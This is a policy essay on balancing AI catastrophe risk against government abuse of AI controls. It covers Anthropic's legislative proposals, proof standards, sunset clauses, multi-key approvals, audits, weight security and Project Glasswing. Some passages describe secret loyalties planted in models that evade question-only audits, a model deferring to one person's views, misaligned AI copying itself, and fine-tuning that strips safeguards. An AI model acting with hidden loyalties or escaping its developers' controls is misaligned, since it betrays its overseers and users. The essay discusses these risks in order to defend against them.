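Requiring officials to give written reasons commits them to one explanation that others can check. If the Commerce Department had needed to describe the Fable jailbreak in writing, outside experts could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models found the same flaws. Officials can weaken this safeguard by classifying the reasons or writing something too general to check. They can also fairly object that a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. A law could let them give the details to a judge immediately and publish them once the company has fixed the problem.

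Judges are the strongest check in the American system, and Judge Lin's injunction shows that they can act within weeks. But they can review only the cases someone brings. OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6, which left no order to challenge. Anthropic alleged that officials phoned its customers and urged them to stop doing business with it, and Ball notes that this kind of pressure is very hard to sue over. Another Just Security article on the June order predicts that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. They probably would, but officials have obtained much the same result through requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

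The Constitution may restrict even a well-written statute. American courts are suspicious of any system that requires permission to speak. Where they allow one, they expect clear standards and a prompt decision, and they make the government justify a refusal in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should have these protections, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government few ways to regulate open models. If so, open release may have the strongest legal protection, even though it is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

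### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has made two proposals that combine these tools very differently. The first, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), came out in June and gives legislators options to choose from. The second is a draft bill that the company gave privately to congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October.

| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
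| Who could block a model | A government agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What they would have to show | Missing or inadequate tests, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Effect of a tester's finding | Enough for the agency to seek a remedy | The court owes it no deference |
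| Who could be a tester | Possibly only those with a government licence | Anyone who registers and self-certifies |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's account of the thresholds in the draft. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Testers who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the testers if the payment did not depend on the result.

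*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the June ideas into legislative language, but this is only partly true. The June framework did include court enforcement as an option. But it mentioned imminent danger as a reason for officials to act faster, with a temporary block that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the draft, the government cannot block a model unless the danger is imminent.

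In June, Anthropic suggested that the agency should have to rely on test results and be unable to act on its own view of the risk. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft instead makes the Commerce Department build its own case, separate from any independent tester's findings. The court must also consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

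Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself after an attack by a capricious government. That is an understandable reaction to the June shutdown, but it leads to a badly balanced law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the wording on state laws after the criticism.

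### How much proof is enough?

The right standard of proof depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that blocking a safe model costs C, that releasing a dangerous one costs D, and that q is the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking has the lower expected loss when qD is greater than (1 − q)C, which gives:

q > C/(C + D)

If wrongly blocking a model would cost customers and the developer $1 billion, and the danger is a cyberattack that would also cost $1 billion, the government should block the model only if q is above 50 per cent. If the danger is a pandemic a thousand times as costly, the government should block it when q is above about 0.1 per cent. Judges would probably interpret "imminent risk" as requiring a much higher probability than 0.1 per cent. The draft's standard therefore makes sense for the smallest disasters it covers but is much too high for the largest. A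 better law would require less proof when the possible harm is greater.

The risk of tyranny raises the probability of disaster needed to justify a block, but that standard can still be low. Suppose every wrongful block also had a 1 per cent chance of helping to entrench a ruler, and that this would be as bad as the pandemic. A wrongful block would then cost $11 billion instead of $1 billion, and the standard would rise to about 1.1 per cent. These figures hold only if the evidence is honest. An official who can invent a test result can meet a standard of 50 per cent almost as easily as one of 1 per cent. It therefore matters more that the evidence comes from someone the president does not control than that it shows disaster is likely.

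Requiring regulators to show that harm is imminent causes further delay. A model might be able to give excellent help with a biological weapon for months before anyone used it to make one, and until then the company's lawyers could argue that no attack was imminent. If the company had published the model's weights by then, the regulator would achieve very little by winning the case.

The temporary block in the June framework seems a better compromise, because officials could act immediately but would have to justify the block soon afterwards. With a 14-day limit in June, Fable would have returned five days earlier unless a judge had agreed to keep it offline. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing a new block on the same evidence as soon as the old one ended.

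### Powers that are harder to renew each time

The history of the PATRIOT Act shows that renewals under an ordinary sunset clause can become routine. *The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article by Ackerman, proposes a stronger sunset clause for terrorist emergencies. The president could act alone for only a week or two, after which a majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent.

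In the US House of Representatives, Ackerman's highest step of 80 per cent means 348 of 435 members, so any 88 could end the emergency after about six months. The rising threshold lets legislators act in panic at first but makes the emergency harder to extend later. The House passed the PATRIOT Act with 84 per cent of the votes cast, enough to clear even the highest step, but an extension in May 2011 got only 62 per cent.

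The schedule suits a temporary block on one company's model quite well. By the time a block needed 80 per cent, open models might have nearly caught up in hacking, so lifting it might give attackers little. The schedule is a bad fit for permanent dangers, because they do not fade after six months. If AI made biological weapons easy to produce, a fifth of the House could remove the country's protection while the danger remained. Ordinary testing rules should therefore not expire this way, but emergency powers to shut down data centres or search people's computers should.

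Requiring increasingly large majorities also works only if the opposition can still vote. Germany's Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, and Hitler got it after locking up opponents.

### Powers that need several people's consent

Legal limits work only if officials obey them or someone can force them to. A technical limit can apply before anyone goes to court. For example, engineers can divide a cryptographic key among several people so that a system for shutting down data centres or searching private records runs only if enough of them approve.

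Suppose, with invented numbers, that each keyholder decides independently and approves 20 per cent of abusive requests and 90 per cent of justified ones.

| Who must approve | Abusive request succeeds | Justified request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person acting alone | 20% | 90% |
| All three keyholders | 0.8% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 97% |

Requiring all three keyholders to approve a request almost eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified requests. Requiring any two to approve prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified requests than trusting one person, because one keyholder who is too compliant or too cautious can't decide the outcome alone.

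As with Bostrom's structured transparency, these gains disappear if a leader can replace the people whose consent is needed. An abusive request will then succeed at least 20 per cent of the time. The keys should therefore go to people appointed by different institutions, such as a court, the opposition in Congress and the testing agency. Even then, a president with enough time could order engineers to build another system without the lock. The keys are most useful against a sudden seizure of power, when a delay of a few days might give others time to resist.

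The law must also specify what happens to a block when the keyholders disagree. If it continues until they agree to lift it, one or two loyal appointees can keep a rival company's model offline. If it expires unless they agree to renew it, one or two stubborn keyholders can allow the release of a dangerous model. Letting the block expire is usually the better default for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because officials can impose it again if new evidence appears. A block on open weights should last until a court has ruled, because the developer can publish them within minutes after it ends.

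## Measures that lower both risks

Legal limits on regulators make strict controls safer, but a government that uses them still has to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. Some measures reduce both. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who study risk regulation, called such a measure a *risk-superior move* in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. It lowers both the *target risk*, which policymakers set out to reduce, and the *countervailing risk*, which their policy would otherwise create.

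Graham and Wiener's clearest example is car airbags. By 1997, American passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Choosing how strong to make them means choosing a point on what Graham and Wiener call the *risk protection frontier*, the best combinations of protection that a society can get with its present methods. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant moves the frontier outwards, so that fewer adults and fewer children die.

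Governments should look for measures that lower both risks before accepting a trade-off, because such measures avoid most of the disagreements about AI policy. Two people can prefer a policy that makes both tyranny and mass attacks less likely even if they disagree about which is worse or how likely each is.

A safeguard that directly reduces only one risk can end up lowering both. In the earlier invented formula with k = 1, the best level of control left a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe from weak control and a 5 per cent chance of entrenched power. Suppose better checks on officials halve the chance of entrenched power at every level of control. Stricter control then adds less risk, so the best level of control, x, rises from about 0.50 to about 0.65. The two chances fall to about 4.3 and 4.2 per cent.

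The search for measures that lower both risks has limits. Engineers improved airbags after some had killed children, but Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, points out that nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that ends civilisation. People can also use talk of balancing risks to promote a technology they already favour. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* reviews such arguments about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It concludes that they seem likely to encourage too much reliance on that technology instead of revealing options that lower several risks at once. Anyone who says that an AI safeguard lowers both risks should therefore have to explain how it lowers each one.

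### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Alignment research may not lower both risks, even though almost everyone wants AI systems to do what people intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques increase the risk that people will cause a catastrophe by misusing AI. They use "misuse" broadly, to include a small group using AGI to dominate everyone else.

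They argue that a badly misaligned system may be dangerous, but nobody can rely on it to carry out a long plan. A dictator needs AI systems that follow orders, and so does a terrorist who wants help over many months. Techniques that make AI more obedient and predictable remove the obstacle of unreliability for both.

One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Developers usually want a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities also make it more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counters this, but a small amount of further training can cheaply undo that protection. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model gives the feedback instead of people. Its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious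 systems".

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, and the same method can do the opposite. Ordinary users can't do this because it requires access to the model's internals. Developers have that access, and so does anyone who steals the weights or downloads an open model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider misuse by developers the most straightforward case.

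Even *corrigibility*, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, can help the wrong people. It lets people fix a system whose developers gave it bad goals by mistake, but it also lets whoever controls a well-behaved system give it worse goals. A system with fixed goals would be less useful to a plotter whose plans keep changing, but those goals might come to differ from what people want, which is a form of misalignment.

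Some approaches partly avoid the trade-off. Research on *robustness* aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This could stop jailbreaks without making the model obey a wider range of orders, though a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be very hard to correct. Developers could also align a model with the interests of everyone it might affect, not only those of its owner. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but someone with the weights could retrain the model to serve a smaller group.

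The argument that alignment research raises the risk of misuse is stronger for would-be rulers than for terrorists. A terrorist may need only a few correct answers, which existing models are obedient enough to give if their safeguards fail, whereas a would-be ruler needs systems that stay obedient for years. But alignment research would make an AI takeover less likely, so someone who thinks misalignment is the greater danger should still support it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and examine only a few techniques.

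They are more hopeful about social measures, which they think often bring "uniform improvements". Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, and making AI companies check who their customers are. This view is too optimistic when a measure gives the state new powers. An outside assessment can lower both risks if the assessor is independent, but it can also give a president a way to punish a company.

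### Audits and rules on use

Forethought recommends rules about what AI systems may do for the people in charge of them. Developers would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. Government AI systems would not serve a political party. These rules can go into contracts with government departments and into a *model spec*, a document describing how a model should behave. They lower both risks because a model that refuses to help with illegal hacking would refuse a general as well as a criminal.

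A model might only appear to follow its rules, so auditors also need to look for hidden aims. A plotter could plant such an aim, or it could arise by accident in training, and the same search might find either. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI among the possible attackers, along with foreign states, insiders and terrorists, because such an AI could have direct access to the systems that train other models.

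How well audits work depends on what the auditors can access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while a team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors can also only question the models they audit. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that such audits miss.

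That paper still describes the problem as manageable, because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular. Auditors could list the likely beneficiaries, such as a company's chief executive or the head of state, and check whether the model treats any of them differently. Outsiders have already caught one widely used model looking up a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, although a competent plotter would hide the loyalty much better.

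Rules on how AI is used can fail if a leader removes them. Forethought argues that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this in 2026. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon punished it, and a government can usually look for a supplier with fewer objections. Contract terms would be stronger if a law required every supplier to include them. Forethought also hopes that many potential plotters are opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups.

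Planning a coup can look like ordinary lobbying until someone compares many conversations, so Forethought wants companies to keep logs and monitor them for suspicious patterns. But those logs would also contain the strategies of innocent campaigners, and they would help little in an army, where a single bad order could be enough for a coup.

Auditors can become gatekeepers themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the official US bodies able to test advanced models all belong to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. The executive also buys the companies' products, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law, so a company might, without being asked, adjust its models to please the officials who test them.

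The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, and publishes its results where possible. A company could then resist pressure to insert a hidden loyalty by truthfully saying that someone else would probably find it. This would work less well if the president's party controlled Congress, but it would still help because a plotter would have to deceive or control two sets of auditors. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. That figure would be higher if they used the same methods, because they would tend to miss the same things.

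### Security for model weights

Strong security keeps terrorists and foreign governments from stealing a model and removing its safeguards. It also makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. Security lowers the risk of a coup only if it also restrains people inside the company, including its chief executive. Forethought considers senior insiders the greatest threat, because they might have permission to use models without safeguards, or the power to demand it.

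Several ordinary precautions would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model or misuse it. More than one person could review all the code used in training, and different teams could control different stages, so that a plotter would need accomplices. The company could require staff to get a colleague's approval before running a model without safeguards. Once training ends, it could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies in several places. If a later fingerprint didn't match, the company would know that someone had altered the model. This check wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that a plotter had inserted before the company took the first fingerprint.

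These precautions are hard to apply in daily research. Engineers often *fine-tune* models, which means giving them a little extra training for a particular purpose. Any fine-tuning could remove a safeguard, and Forethought admits that nobody yet has a robust defence against this. Logging every experiment would slow research and could give the company's opponents evidence to use in court, so executives would have respectable reasons to relax the rules.

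Securing a model can mean protecting its secrecy or its integrity. Secrecy means keeping the weights from outsiders. Integrity, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes it, means that nobody can secretly change the weights, the training data or the training systems. Secrecy reduces theft but gives insiders exclusive access, and a leader could use it as an excuse to keep auditors out. Integrity protects against secret loyalties without reducing anyone's access to the finished model. When money or staff are short, integrity is the better measure for someone who worries about both catastrophes.

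### Shared access and several suppliers

Letting more people use the strongest models reduces the danger of exclusive access, but some abilities are too dangerous to make public. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities. The last column gives one way each arrangement could fail.

| Ability | Who should have access | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it | One leader controls all the bodies |
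| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | A defender exploits a flaw instead of fixing it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Someone leaks the methods to a reckless rival |
| Political strategy | Usually the public, or at least all political parties | Extremists also get better advice |

Sharing hacking ability is the hardest case. Suppose 200 organisations receive a model with reduced safeguards, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year that someone inside it abuses the model. The chance of at least one case of abuse in a year is about 63 per cent. Keeping the model on the developer's servers limits the danger, because the developer can monitor the organisations and cut them off. But the developer then still decides who can use the model, which is the problem that sharing was supposed to reduce.

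Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one secret loyalty, or one accidental flaw, can't affect every weapon. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of delivering disloyal systems, an army with a single supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being entirely disloyal. With three suppliers that each provide a third of its systems, the chance that most of the army is disloyal falls to 2.8 per cent, but the chance that at least a third is disloyal rises to 27 per cent.

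Buying military robots from several suppliers is safer only if the loyal robots can stop the disloyal ones. With three suppliers, a disloyal third of the army might be enough for a coup if it moved first, since plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions. The suppliers also have to be independent, because if they all used the same AI model to write their software, a loyalty hidden in that model could spread to every weapon. And having several suppliers gives no protection against a head of state who openly orders all of them to make robots that obey him.

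### Defensive acceleration and resilience

The measures described so far try to keep AI out of the wrong hands or make it refuse bad orders. Another approach is to make attacks less harmful when those efforts fail. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called for *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, especially those that don't require a central authority. Examples include better ventilation against airborne diseases and software that is harder to hack.

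The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for *resilience*, the ability to limit and recover from harm, over *nonproliferation*, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation will be hard to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, and that it leaves society dependent on a few developers whose mistakes would affect everyone. For example, a model often has no information about whether the email it is writing will be used for fraud, so they would rather improve the systems that catch fraudulent emails.

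Resilience directly reduces the risk from weak control. It also reduces the demand for strict control, since a government has less reason to monitor every laboratory if an outbreak is unlikely to become a pandemic. And by preventing some disasters, it prevents some of the emergencies in which leaders seize new powers.

Whether pandemic monitoring lowers both risks depends on its design. Testing sewage for unusual viruses may reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor, and a sample from a large town reveals nothing about any one resident. A system that tracked each person's movements and contacts might find infections more precisely, but it would also be useful to the secret police. Sewage tests combined with clean air and stocks of good masks are much closer to a risk-superior move. They would still not be enough if a virus spread quickly before anyone noticed, or if vaccines took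 many months to produce.

Buterin has accepted that defence may not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that large-scale AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly approval. One approval would cover every such chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips while leaving a favoured country's running. This is a cleverer design than a licensing office that decides case by case, but any one of the three bodies could halt the world's advanced AI, and a state able to make its own chips could secretly leave out the shutdown mechanism.

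### What early access did for defenders

Software offers the best test of resilience so far. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began *Project Glasswing*, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the total number of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000 by October.

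*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American technology firms in the project with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, reported about half as many in the software of firms with access. They reported more in other firms' software, so some of the benefit spread beyond the project.

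The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's results address a serious worry by showing that defenders can use a powerful model to fix many more flaws without helping attackers, but they don't show that there were fewer attacks.

The results look much worse for open-source software, which many companies use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched only 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in November, when it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

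Some of this gap comes from poor records. VulnCheck had earlier found that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, and that its entries did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. But even if the true number of open-source fixes were ten times higher, more than 90 per cent of the findings would remain unfixed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* says Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

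More reports of software flaws don't always help the people who have to review them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Each false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

Time matters because open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and by November Glasswing had used up about seven. Publishing a fix may also endanger every hospital or small business that has not installed it yet, because attackers can learn from it. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

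Slow adoption of AI may favour attackers, at least for a while. A criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital has to test an update before installing it. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect AI to change society slowly, partly because organisations take years to adopt new technology.

Patching is also only part of defence. Nobody was watching the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, so the test doesn't show whether good security staff using AI models of their own would have stopped the attack. A test with such defenders would be more useful for judging resilience than another on an undefended network.

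Early access also lets a company decide whose software becomes safer first. Mosk found that the restricted release had opened a security gap between firms in different countries. Anthropic has since widened access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access in October. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make these decisions fairer, and an outside body could hear the appeals.

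The case for resilience is fairly strong for large software firms, much weaker for the open-source projects they depend on, and weaker still for biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Open-source projects mainly lack people to check reports, write fixes and help others install them. Governments and AI companies could pay for that work now without gaining any new power over who may use AI.
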